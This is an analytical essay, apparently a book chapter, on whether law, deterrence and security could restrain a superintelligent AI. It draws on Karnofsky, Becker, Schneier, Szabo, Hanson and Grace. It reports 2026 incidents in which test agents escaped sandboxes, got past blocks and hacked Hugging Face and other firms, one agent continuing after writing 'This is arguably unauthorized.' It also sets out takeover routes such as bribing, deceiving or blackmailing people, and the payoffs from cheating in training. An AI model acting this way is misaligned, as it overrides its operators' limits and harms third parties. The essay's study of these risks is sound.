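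Current AI systems come closest to the hypothetical superintelligent machine in hacking skill. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown weaknesses of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Few human hackers could do either alone. The rating is OpenAI's assessment of its own product, and it applies when the model has suitable tools and access.

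Running several copies of an AI is already routine. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, two thirds of its researchers ran four or more agents at once at busy times. But these agents run on the company's computers, and people supply everything that keeps them working.

A hostile machine that depended on people to run power stations and chip factories would have a reason to keep them alive, much as a ransomware gang needs companies that can pay. That reason would weaken as robots took over the work. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker doubt that loyalty would replace it. They suspect that even a human mind copied into a computer might lose its allegiance to humanity once it no longer felt hunger or tiredness. They also point out that thousands of years of law, religion and punishment have not made people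 safe. A superintelligence could get away with more than anyone, and they note that people usually misbehave in proportion to what they can get away with.

### Karnofsky's calculation

Holden Karnofsky argues that machines could defeat humanity through numbers alone, without being geniuses. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines an AI system that can do anything a remote worker can do on a computer, but nothing more. He then works out how many copies its makers could run.

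The answer depends on the difference between training a system and running it. Training takes a huge amount of computation but happens once, much as Microsoft spent a fortune developing Windows while each customer can run it cheaply. Karnofsky adapts figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumes that such a system arrives in about 2036. He assumes that training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that one copy needs 10^14 operations a second to run. The computation used for training could therefore run a single copy for

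10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

A year has about 32 million seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years, enough to run 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones.

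The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took the computers a year, they could run 300 million copies at a time, and if it took three months, about 1.2 billion. If each copy needed ten times as much computation, the figure for a year of training would fall to 30 million, which would still be a very large workforce.

Prices in 2026 suggest that the copies might not be so cheap. According to Infobae, the average OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at the prices the company charges customers, and got the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time. At that rate, about $420 per working day, 300 million agents would cost about $46 trillion a year, more than a third of what the world economy produces. The company's own costs may be much lower than its prices, and Karnofsky's machine would run on computers that its makers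 already had. But the figure of 300 million is the number of copies the hardware could support, and someone would still have to pay for the electricity.

Karnofsky sets aside why the machines would attack and assumes they would coordinate against humanity. Copies of one system have the same training, so they probably have the same faults, and they might cooperate more readily than 300 million strangers. But if half of them stayed loyal to people, the attackers would lose their numerical advantage. Karnofsky considers the objection that different companies' machines would keep one another in check. He replies that this wouldn't help if machines in general had goals that conflicted with human ones and were willing to work together, though nobody knows whether they would be.

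### From intelligence to physical power

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that intelligence turns so easily into physical power. As Rendall and colleagues describe his view, countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against methods that a superintelligence devised. Sceptics also point out that a brilliant idea changes nothing until it has gone through procurement and production. Aum Shinrikyo's failed sarin plant supports them, since even a machine that was a far better chemist than the cult's members would still need a working plant.

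Thinking faster would help a superintelligent machine less than it seems. Torres calculates that a simulated human brain could do the work of an eight-year PhD in under five minutes, which implies thinking nearly a million times faster than a person. It could read and reason at that speed, but bacteria would still take hours or days to grow in a dish. Many kinds of research and nearly all manufacturing would take longer than this calculation suggests.

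Karnofsky argues that machines could get people to do the physical work for them. They could pay, deceive or blackmail people, or promise them good treatment after a takeover. These people could buy property and rent computers in their own names, so the authorities might see only ordinary businesses. Companies and armies might also hand over control of robots and drones simply because the machines ran them well. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they think they can win.

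This answer is more convincing for a machine that can wait. A sudden takeover would require weapons and factories that the machine didn't yet control, while a patient machine could let people build them for it over many years. But the delay would give people more time to notice, and the more helpers the machine recruited, the more likely one of them would talk. Fearon's objection therefore counts mainly against a takeover within days or weeks. Some writers reply that people can't predict what a superintelligence could do, just as gorillas can't predict what humans could do, but this argument could be used to defend almost any claim about its powers.

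### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that society as a whole improves faster than any one part of it. For example, an AI company buys its chips and electricity from others, takes many of its ideas from published research and has rivals who copy what works. If Hanson is right, no single machine is likely to get far ahead of everyone else. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would be an exception, because one system would use its improvements to make further ones faster than they could spread to others.

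In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when AI progress could reach self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers, the computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. They show that an intelligence explosion might not follow once machines can design better machines, because each new discovery may be harder to make than the last. I. J. Good had thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

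In their model, progress depends on the efficiency of the methods for training AI, meaning how little computation they need to reach a given level of ability. A gain in efficiency affects the next gain in two ways. It changes how hard further discoveries are to make, and it produces more capable AI that can help with the research. Let *s* be the percentage change in the pace of discovery when efficiency rises by 1%, leaving aside the help from better AI. Let *c* be the percentage gain in AI capability from the same 1% rise, and *r* the percentage increase in the pace of discovery from each 1% gain in capability. Acceleration sustains itself if

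*s* + (*c* × *r*) > 1

With invented values of 0.4 for *s*, 0.5 for *c* and 0.8 for *r*, the total is 0.8. Progress continues, but its percentage growth rate gradually falls unless people add more researchers or computers. If AI becomes more useful in research and *r* rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates on its own. The total could later fall back below 1, for example if researchers ran short of computers for experiments.

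Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough estimate from real data, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since companies introduced AI coding agents, and think it has been rising. Over ten points, gains of 9% would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about 4 times for gains of 15%.

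The 9% is based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and such reports can be misleading. METR (2026), which tests AI systems, criticised a report by Anthropic on the risks of automated research partly for this reason. It found that Anthropic's staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. METR also noted that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

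In November 2026 METR published its own assessment of Anthropic, after 11 weeks with access to confidential research and unreleased models. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it called this figure uncertain. If the estimate is right, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR saw no conclusive sign of a major obstacle in the coming year, but it found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the essential stages of training entirely by itself.

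Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is sceptical of this evidence. Anthropic commissioned the assessment shortly before it planned to sell shares to the public, and it withheld what METR considered the most useful evidence, saying that competitors might benefit. METR had criticised Anthropic earlier in the year, so it was not a compliant reviewer, but outsiders can't check its main estimate. Even if the estimate is right, a company can improve at nearly twice its old pace without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining. The estimate also doesn't refute Hanson, because it compares Anthropic with its own past and doesn't measure whether the rest of the industry is falling behind.

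OpenAI has published signs of a similar trend. Infobae reports that the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. The agents handled 79% of the jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those writing code for the systems that run finished models.

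*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a research survey published in September, found that AI systems could keep useful changes to themselves and, in limited settings, get better at making further changes. It found no proof that improvement reliably accelerates. The November figures from OpenAI and METR show AI doing more of the work, but they don't show that each improvement makes the next one come faster when people and computing power stay the same.

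People still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. One said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Other researchers complained that agents had poor judgement about which research was worth doing and produced poor work that needed close checking. One had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for much longer.

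## Would the law and security that restrain criminals restrain a superintelligent machine?

Even a very capable machine with the wrong goals might do little harm if it had good reasons to obey the law. People have several such reasons, but it isn't obvious which of them would apply to a machine.

### How the law restrains people

An accountant who could steal from her firm may choose not to because she fears prison. This is deterrence, the prevention of an act by the expectation of punishment. If she steals anyway and is imprisoned, she can't rob the firm from her cell, even if she doesn't mind being there. Criminologists call this incapacitation.

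Most people don't need law or security to keep them from crime. They would be ashamed to steal, or have never seriously considered it, and their friends would think less of them if they stole. The police rely on this, since they can't watch everyone.

The law also needs a state stronger than the people who break it. A burglar might outfight one police officer, but more would come. Large criminal organisations sometimes win for a while. In October 2019 Mexican security forces captured Ovidio Guzmán, a son of the drug trafficker known as El Chapo, in Culiacán. His cartel sent gunmen into the streets, and the government released him the same day to stop the fighting. Soldiers caught him again in January 2023, and Mexico extradited him to the United States that September. The cartel had beaten the forces in one city, but the state had many more soldiers and could try again.

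### Becker's condition

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968, treats crime as a choice people make by weighing what they might gain against what they might suffer. The economist Gary Becker accepted that many people would refuse to commit a crime even if they would gain from it, but if everyone were like that, nobody would need police or prisons.

Let *G* be the gain from an offence, *p* the probability of punishment and *f* its severity, measured as the amount the offender would pay to avoid it. In the simplest version, where the offender keeps the gain even if caught and neither likes nor dislikes risk, punishment deters the offence if

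*p* × *f* > *G*

Suppose a clerk could steal $100,000, has a 20% chance of getting caught, and would pay $600,000 to avoid the prison sentence. The expected punishment is 20% of $600,000, or $120,000, which is more than he would gain, so he doesn't steal. If the chance of getting caught falls to 10%, the expected punishment is only $60,000, so he steals. The state could deter him again with a sentence he would pay more than $1 million to avoid. Governments are tempted to make up for less policing with longer sentences, because imprisoning a few people for a long time can cost less than hiring enough police to catch many.

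Dollars can stand for whatever a machine cares about, which may not be money. In the table, one figure changes at a time.

| Offender (all figures invented) | Gain | Chance of punishment | Severity | Expected punishment | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | $100,000 | 20% | $600,000 | $120,000 | Yes |
| Machine that is rarely caught | $100,000 | 1% | $600,000 | $6,000 | No |
| Machine that does not mind the penalty | $100,000 | 20% | $0 | $0 | No |

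A penalty worth more than $10 million would deter the machine that is rarely caught. But a penalty can't take more than everything the machine has, so if the machine values its whole future at less than $10 million, no penalty is large enough. Better policing would help in that case, but it wouldn't deter a machine that doesn't mind the penalty, even if punishment were certain.

Deletion might also be a smaller penalty for a machine that has copies. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for controlling machines at least as capable as people, suggests that copies of one mind may be better understood as parts of a whole than as separate individuals. If a thousand copies share a goal and the police delete one, the other 999 can still pursue it. For a human gang member, having accomplices who are still free does much less to soften the punishment.

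A machine that expects to defeat the police and the army needs a different calculation, because if it wins, nobody will be left to punish it. Let *w* be its chance of winning, *V* the amount by which winning would be better than obeying the law, and *f* what it would lose by failing. The threat deters it if

(1 − *w*) × *f* > *w* × *V*

Suppose failure would cost the machine $600,000, as before, but control of the world would be worth $100 million. Even with only a 1% chance of winning, its expected gain of $1 million would exceed its expected loss of $594,000, so it would try.

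That result depends on how ambitious the machine's goal is. A machine with a modest goal could achieve nearly all of it lawfully, so winning might be worth only $60,000 more to it than obeying. It would then attack only if its chance of winning were above 91%. The threat that fails to deter a machine with unlimited ambitions would work quite well against this one. Because deterrence depends partly on the machine's goals, it can't entirely replace getting those goals right.

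Fleury (2019), in the encyclopedia entry *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, explains that in Becker's analysis the best amount of crime for society is the amount that minimises the combined cost of crime and of fighting it, which usually isn't zero. A town that tolerates a little shoplifting is behaving sensibly, because stopping the last shoplifter would cost far more than he steals. It would not be sensible to tolerate even one offence that caused human extinction, so a system that tolerates some offences to save money is the wrong model for preventing extinction.

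### When no punishment makes sense

In 2014 two Swiss artists let a program spend $100 a week in bitcoin on random goods from an anonymous online black market. It bought fake designer jeans, a baseball cap with a hidden camera, ten ecstasy tablets and a fake Hungarian passport. The security expert Bruce Schneier discussed the program in his January 2015 essay *When Thinking Machines Break the Law*. Courts normally blame the person who controls a machine, just as they blame a burglar and not his lockpick. But the more a machine decides for itself, the weaker its link to any such person, and Schneier asked the harder question of what the law could then do to the machine.

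Schneier considered whether the methods that restrain people would work on machines. A host stops inviting a rude guest, and the guest's friends may shun him, but a machine probably wouldn't feel shame or care what other machines thought. It wouldn't obey out of respect for authority either. Schneier asked what it would mean to fine a machine, and whether imprisoning one would make sense. He thought the threat of execution would have no effect unless someone had deliberately given the machine a wish to survive. He expected that people would try to program morality into machines and would get it wrong.

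Schneier's main point is that the legal system works after the event, by catching and convicting offenders so that others will be afraid to copy them, and fails completely if no punishment makes sense. He compared thinking machines to suicide terrorists, who made people realise after 11 September 2001 that some attackers don't care what happens to them afterwards. Ordinary security depends on fear more than it seems to. Most door locks wouldn't stop a determined thief for long, and he argued that they work only because law and custom keep the overwhelming majority of people honest.

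The comparison with suicide terrorists supports Schneier's point about threats, but it also shows that the law can restrain people it can't frighten. Governments can't frighten a suicide bomber, but they can arrest him beforehand for plotting or collecting explosives. Some of the plotters whom MI5 and the police have stopped may not have feared prison. The law can also restrain a machine without frightening it. Schneier added in a postscript to his essay that the shopping program was "under arrest", and it couldn't buy more ecstasy while in custody. OpenAI regained control of its agents after the Hugging Face break-in without needing to frighten them. Schneier's argument shows that threats may be useless against machines, but to show that the law as a whole would be useless, he would also need to assume that nobody could catch and hold them. That might be true of a superintelligence, but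 mostly because of its abilities rather than its lack of fear.

He may also have dismissed the threat of execution too quickly. If instrumental convergence is correct, almost any machine would have a reason to avoid shutdown. That is a reason to think such a machine dangerous, but it also means people could threaten it with shutdown.

The threat of shutdown deters a machine only if obeying people makes shutdown less likely. A commentary published by LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, points out that people will want to switch off or reprogram any AI system whose goals differ from theirs. Suppose a machine expects a 90% chance of shutdown if it attacks people and an 85% chance if it obeys them. Attacking raises the risk by only five percentage points, so the threat hardly deters it. Guards face much the same problem with a prisoner serving life without parole. Some scholars propose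 giving AI systems legal rights so that the systems have something to lose.

Training offers another way to discourage a machine, and Schneier's essay leaves it out. In many kinds of training, a program scores each thing an AI system does and adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Suppose a system gets 10 points for cheating on a task, loses 50 if the trainers notice, and gets nothing for an honest failure. If the trainers notice one time in ten, cheating earns an average of

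10 − (0.1 × 50) = 5 points

so training makes cheating more common. If they notice three times in ten, cheating loses an average of 5 points and gradually disappears. This is Becker's condition again, except that the penalty changes the machine itself and doesn't depend on fear. It has the same weakness, though. Trainers can penalise only what they notice, and they might notice very little of what a superintelligent machine was doing.

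Schneier's prediction that machines would lack anything like shame or respect for authority also looks less certain than it did in 2015. Companies now train AI systems on vast amounts of human writing, which often expresses both, and chatbots often refuse requests on moral or legal grounds. But a machine can still break rules it has learned well, as the Hugging Face agents did.

### Security that does not depend on fear

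Wei Dai's *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* opens with a quotation in which Nick Szabo dismisses questions about the goals of future machines as vague and irrelevant. He thought the only useful questions were about computer security, especially the security of property rights. If people could protect computers as well as they can protect an encrypted message, it wouldn't matter how clever a hostile program was or what its goals were.

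Szabo's standard was symmetric-key cryptography, in which the same secret key scrambles and unscrambles a message. A common type of key is a string of 128 ones and zeros, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible keys. A computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Intelligence would help only if there were a shortcut. Szabo claimed that no machine could find one, on the condition that the code relies on a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Most experts believe that such functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

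Dai once held a similar view. He wrote a widely used free encryption library, partly to help defend people against something like the hostile superintelligence in Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. He changed his mind for two reasons.

Dai argued that cryptography seemed to be the only field of security in which defenders had the advantage. Szabo had cited a 2004 report on protecting Windows XP from viruses, yet in 2012 malicious software was still getting into the newest operating systems. Even the security programs OpenSSH and OpenSSL had contained mistakes that let attackers in. A thief who can't break a code can look for a mistake in the phone that stores the key, or trick the owner into revealing it. OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra suggests that machines are becoming very good at finding such mistakes. But defenders can use the same skill to find them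 first, so the rating doesn't prove that attackers will always have the advantage, which Dai's argument requires.

Dai's other, more fundamental reason is that nobody can say whether a person or a machine is secure without saying what its goals are and whether someone has tampered with them. Suppose a man lives in a fortress that nobody can break into, and a hostile machine sends him an argument so persuasive that he gives up his own aims and adopts the machine's. He still owns the fortress and everything in it, but the fortress has failed to protect his aims. The machine could do the same to his robot servant, which might go on believing that it served him. Complete security would then be almost the same problem as building a machine with the right goals, a problem Szabo had hoped to avoid. The example assumes that a machine could be that persuasive, but con artists manage something similar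 with much less ability.

Szabo answered in the comments that people could usefully study goals only in actual algorithms. He suggested looking at postconditions, which are tests that a program's results must pass before other programs will accept them. For example, a program that sorts a list of names has to return the same names in alphabetical order. Another program can check this easily, so even a brilliant and malicious sorting program could not cheat. A test for whether a new drug is safe or whether an investment plan serves the client's interests is much harder to write. Szabo's approach protects people to the extent that they can define a good result in advance and check that they have received it, but a superintelligence would be most useful for the work that people find hardest to check.

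### Restraining the strong

Szabo named law and computer security as the two important things to study. He argued that millions of people at least as clever as any AI theorist had developed the law over more than a thousand years and tested it every day against real people with very different values. He didn't think a philosophy invented from scratch could come close to competing with it.

The argument that the law could restrain a superintelligent machine is a serious one, because the law can work without much knowledge of those it governs. A contract works between a saint and a miser as long as both prefer keeping it to paying damages. But so far the law has only had to deal with humans and organisations made up of humans, whose values vary greatly but whose abilities fall within a narrow range.

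A commenter who claimed to be a lawyer disputed Szabo's picture of the law, arguing that its power comes from individuals such as police officers, who may care little about its principles. The commenter added that a legislature can pass a law overturning almost any rule judges have developed, and compared legislators to "backdoors", the hidden entrances that let attackers into a computer. A machine that wanted to escape the law could use persuasion, money or blackmail to get legislators to change it.

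Another commenter observed that "restraining those who are much weaker is easier than restraining those who are strong." Financial firms often outmanoeuvre the officials who regulate them, though both sides are human and the state has far more force. The commenter thought civilian control of the army was a better comparison. Soldiers could overthrow most governments, but in rich democracies they hardly ever try. A constitutional ban on coups can't be enforced against a general whose troops are willing to follow him, and the commenter attributed the soldiers' restraint more to changes in ideology and technology than to law.

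The comparison with soldiers is encouraging because it shows that the strong can serve the weak for generations. It is also worrying, because soldiers grow up among the people they protect and have families there, and many of them would refuse to fire on a crowd. A government can't rely on such ties in a machine, so it would have to instil the loyalty deliberately. The commenter agreed with Szabo to some extent, accepting that people could manage even very capable machines with alien goals if enforcing the law against them turned out to be easy. They disagreed about whether anyone could count on enforcement being easy.

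### Machines that restrain one another

Robin Hanson, who doubts that any one machine could get far ahead of the others, suggests that people might not have to restrain strong machines by themselves. In 2009 he argued that it matters more for machines to obey the law than to share human values. Someone choosing a new country to live in, he wrote, would want capable neighbours to trade with and laws that kept thieves away. They wouldn't look for a country full of weak and stupid people, or check whether the inhabitants shared all their tastes. The same should be true of machines while they are only somewhat more capable than people.

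Once machines were far more capable than people, people would have little to sell them. Hanson compared this later period to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to offer and live on their savings, so they need neighbours who respect property. Machines would need some law to keep the peace among themselves, and if the same law protected people's property, people could live comfortably on a small share of an enormously rich economy. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a similar comparison with old people today. Young people could join together and take old people's savings, but they generally don't.

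Hanson returned to the subject in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had argued that if a powerful machine valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence, people couldn't expect to survive in the long run. Hanson replied that people have the same reasons to fear foreigners, who may become richer than them or attack them. He thinks nations have reduced war and theft through better ways of making commitments and monitoring what others do, rather than by coming to share the same values. He recommends that people and machines live mixed together under the same institutions, so that disputes don't turn into a conflict between the two groups. He acknowledges that some wars still happen, but he doesn't think the mere possibility of a future attack justifies destroying one's neighbours first.

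Hanson also thinks modest savings could support people after their wages fell. At 5% interest a year, $10,000 grows to about $115,000 in 50 years. That helps only if the savings grow faster than the prices of food and land, which machines might bid up. It also requires that people still own their savings.

*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* gives a later version of the argument. Barnett, a researcher, imagines genetically engineered humans who are cleverer, more persuasive and better at deception than everyone else. He doesn't think these abilities alone would lead them to overthrow the government, and he expects them to work mostly within existing institutions. He expects much the same of AI systems, which could trade with people. Barnett is right that ability doesn't imply rebellion. But engineered humans would have parents, childhoods and presumably human feelings, so it is much easier to expect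 cooperation from them than from a machine that might have none of these.

Trade alone would not protect people. Suppose a machine makes $5 a day by trading with a family, but could make $50 a day by putting solar panels and computers on the family's land. It would gain an extra $45 a day by taking the land, unless fighting and legal punishment cost it more than that.

Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 but fewer than 2 million by 1924, after engines had taken over much of their work. Every horse could have kept a job at a low enough wage, but that wage wouldn't have paid for its feed. Hanson, who also mentions horses, would reply that they owned nothing, while people own nearly everything. The example is therefore stronger evidence against relying on human wages than against Hanson's argument, which relies on human property.

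Even secure property might not be enough. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that much cleverer machines could sell people addictive products or talk them into one bad bargain after another, until they had almost nothing left. Because every sale would be voluntary, property law would protect the machine's winnings as firmly as it had protected the people's savings. Laws against fraud would help only if someone could recognise the fraud. Dai's fortress example raises the same problem for beliefs instead of money.

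Katja Grace, a researcher who had doubted Hanson's view before partly accepting it, argues that law has a practical advantage over shared values because outsiders can check whether someone has followed a simple rule much more easily than they can check what someone values. People already regulate companies this way. A company told to make cheap red paint may poison a river to do it, and inspectors can test the water without knowing what its directors care about. Similarly, most people will have to trust a machine's builder that it has good values, but they may be able to see whether it has followed a rule. Grace thinks values would matter most if a single machine suddenly became powerful enough to control everything, because only its maker would have had any influence over it. Law would matter more if machines improved in steps and the rest of society kept its power for a long time.

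### When would strong machines keep the law?

Grace also tried to work out why the strong might uphold a law that protects the weak. She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. A strong robber may overpower a weak victim, but he then has to face everyone else. This can protect even almost powerless people, as long as those who hold most of the power keep the commitment.

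Anyone who wants to overturn the law has to recruit a majority in secret, and any recruit may report the plot. Suppose 1,000 equally powerful machines live under one law and one of them wants to seize all human property. It needs 500 recruits for a majority. If each machine it approaches has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that all 500 keep the secret is about 0.7% (0.99^500). If there are only three machines, the plotter needs one recruit and has a 99% chance of keeping the secret. If one machine is stronger than all the others together, it doesn't need any recruits, so the law can't restrain it.

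The example assumes that the machines decide independently. But a thousand copies of one system might all make the same decision, and so act like a single very powerful machine. Under Grace's account, people would therefore be safer with many different systems of similar strength than with millions of copies of one. Her account also holds only if machines can discover one another's plots and would rather report them than join them.

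Machines might report a plan to rob humans rather than join it, because a successful robbery would set a precedent. If most machines robbed humans together, a majority of them might then rob the rest. Each machine could be among those later victims, so it might decide that keeping the old law was safer. This reason doesn't require sympathy for humans, and it is strongest when no machine can be sure where the robberies would stop.

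Sympathy and conformity also help keep human law stable, but they may not do the same for machines. Most people wouldn't rob the elderly even if they were certain to get away with it, and many do what everyone else does. Machines might have less sympathy than people, and they might be more or less conformist. To judge how well law works without sympathy, Grace looked at how societies treat criminals, foreigners and hated minorities. She thought these groups usually fare better than they would without any law, but she hadn't studied the question extensively.

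Law has sometimes failed badly to restrain the powerful. In 1972 Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, officially decreed that tens of thousands of the country's Asians must leave within 90 days, and his government took over the shops and factories they left behind. Grace uses "law" only for rules that stop one group from dominating another, so by her definition Amin was breaking the law, but that would not have helped the owners. His regime also robbed and killed many other Ugandans, so the rest of the population had good reason to fear the precedent, but their fear didn't protect the Asians.

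The Ugandan case had the feature that worried Grace most, a clear line between the victims and everyone else. Plotters don't need to secretly contact each recruit if everybody already expects the attack to fall on one side of that line. A clear line also makes the precedent less frightening to the attackers, because machines could assume that the robbery would stop at humans. Like Hanson, Grace therefore wanted people and machines to share one legal system, trade with each other and make friends. She also hoped for a wide range of machines and of mixtures of human and machine, so that the two groups would be hard to tell apart. In late 2026 the line is very clear, because people can own property and AI systems can't.

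Sotala and Yampolskiy accept that law might be part of the answer, but they don't think it could work alone. It would need strong enforcement against machines that refused to cooperate. Humans couldn't provide this indefinitely, so some of the enforcers would have to be advanced machines that reliably cared about protecting people. Machines would also have to gain power gradually, because a small group that gained it quickly could take over before any legal system had adapted. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that research should concentrate on building machines with the right values, since the law would need such machines to enforce it.

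## Who is responsible in law when an AI agent breaks into a computer?

The law has not yet had to restrain a superintelligent machine, but in 2026 AI agents broke into computers without any person telling them to. These cases test whether law made for human conduct leaves a gap. They should be relatively easy for the law to handle, because the agents could not resist the state and the companies that ran them have offices, lawyers and plenty of money. If prosecutors and victims struggle even with these cases, they would struggle more with a machine that had no owner.

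### The break-ins of 2026

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with weaker safeguards than it uses for the public. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have had no internet access got online and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. They obtained some private data and login details for parts of its systems. Most of them already had the answers and were trying to satisfy an extra check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include, so the break-in did not help them on the test.

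Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to be linked to such tests, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. There are two accounts of how OpenAI found out, and in both Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July and its investigators made the connection to Hugging Face the next day. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states instead that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging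 Face.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to look through 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of three organisations. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, had left a connection open. Claude got into one company's database, which held several hundred rows of live data, and into another company's web application. It also published a harmful program that ran on 15 outside computers, including one at a security company, whose systems Claude then entered. The two victims Anthropic reached first had noticed nothing, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

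Meta and Google later made similar disclosures. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" during a test for letting a model onto the internet, where it hacked another company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?*

The Australian case began with research rather than a hacking exercise. On 18 June an OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on health care ran into blocks, got past them and entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and three other government systems. Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* explains that the statistics portal holds totals and is separate from the systems that hold individual patients' claims. The government complained mainly that OpenAI took almost three months to tell it.

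### Whose knowledge counts?

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, or *mens rea*, which means intention, knowledge or recklessness. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking since 1986, follows this pattern. Its most widely used provision requires prosecutors to show that someone got into a computer, had no permission, obtained information and meant to get in. The first three would be easy to prove about the agents at Hugging Face, but intent is a problem because no person meant them to go there.

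Kiran Raj, a former senior official at the US Justice Department, told the Associated Press that nothing suggests the companies directed their agents to enter anyone else's network. He thought it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say any of the companies intended the break-ins. The agents themselves may have intended something, but he expected prosecutors to find it hard to attribute that intent to the companies.

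Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, points out in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that OpenAI would be liable if one of its human employees had broken into Hugging Face. Employers generally have to pay for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if they supervised those employees carefully. American federal courts apply a version of this rule to crimes. If an employee commits a crime on the job, partly for the company's benefit, the court can treat the employee's guilty mind as the company's.

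A court can treat a guilty employee's state of mind as the company's. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a court can't convict it or attribute its state of mind to the company. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, said courts had never had to consider intent in anything that wasn't human, and he doubted they were ready to.

This result is strange because the agents left written records of their reasoning. During the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized." Anthropic's three models reacted in ways that a criminal court would distinguish if they had been people. Claude Opus 4.7 concluded that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. An unreleased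 model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

In a person, the first reaction would be good evidence of knowledge, and a jury would have to decide whether the second was an honest mistake or an excuse. But a model's written reasoning may not show what caused its behaviour, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. Under present law, the model's notes can at most help to show what people at the companies knew or should have noticed.

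Prosecutors would therefore have to look for a guilty mind among those people. One way might be to show wilful blindness, according to a law firm's advice to clients published by Mondaq. American courts can treat someone as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. In a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court required both a belief that the fact was highly probable and deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

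OpenAI had chances to learn what its agents were doing. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the managers who dealt with it did not know what those messages meant, and the tests resumed within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Missing a warning is careless, but it is not wilful blindness unless somebody chose not to look. OpenAI attributes what happened to poor communication between teams, an explanation it has an obvious interest in giving.

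Recklessness would be easier to prove than intention. Michael Zweiback, who used to run the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, thinks the Justice Department could use existing laws against a company that tested its agents recklessly. If an agent did substantial damage, he said, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He said prosecutors would have to show that the company was at least reckless, meaning that it was "substantially certain the crime would occur" and went ahead anyway.

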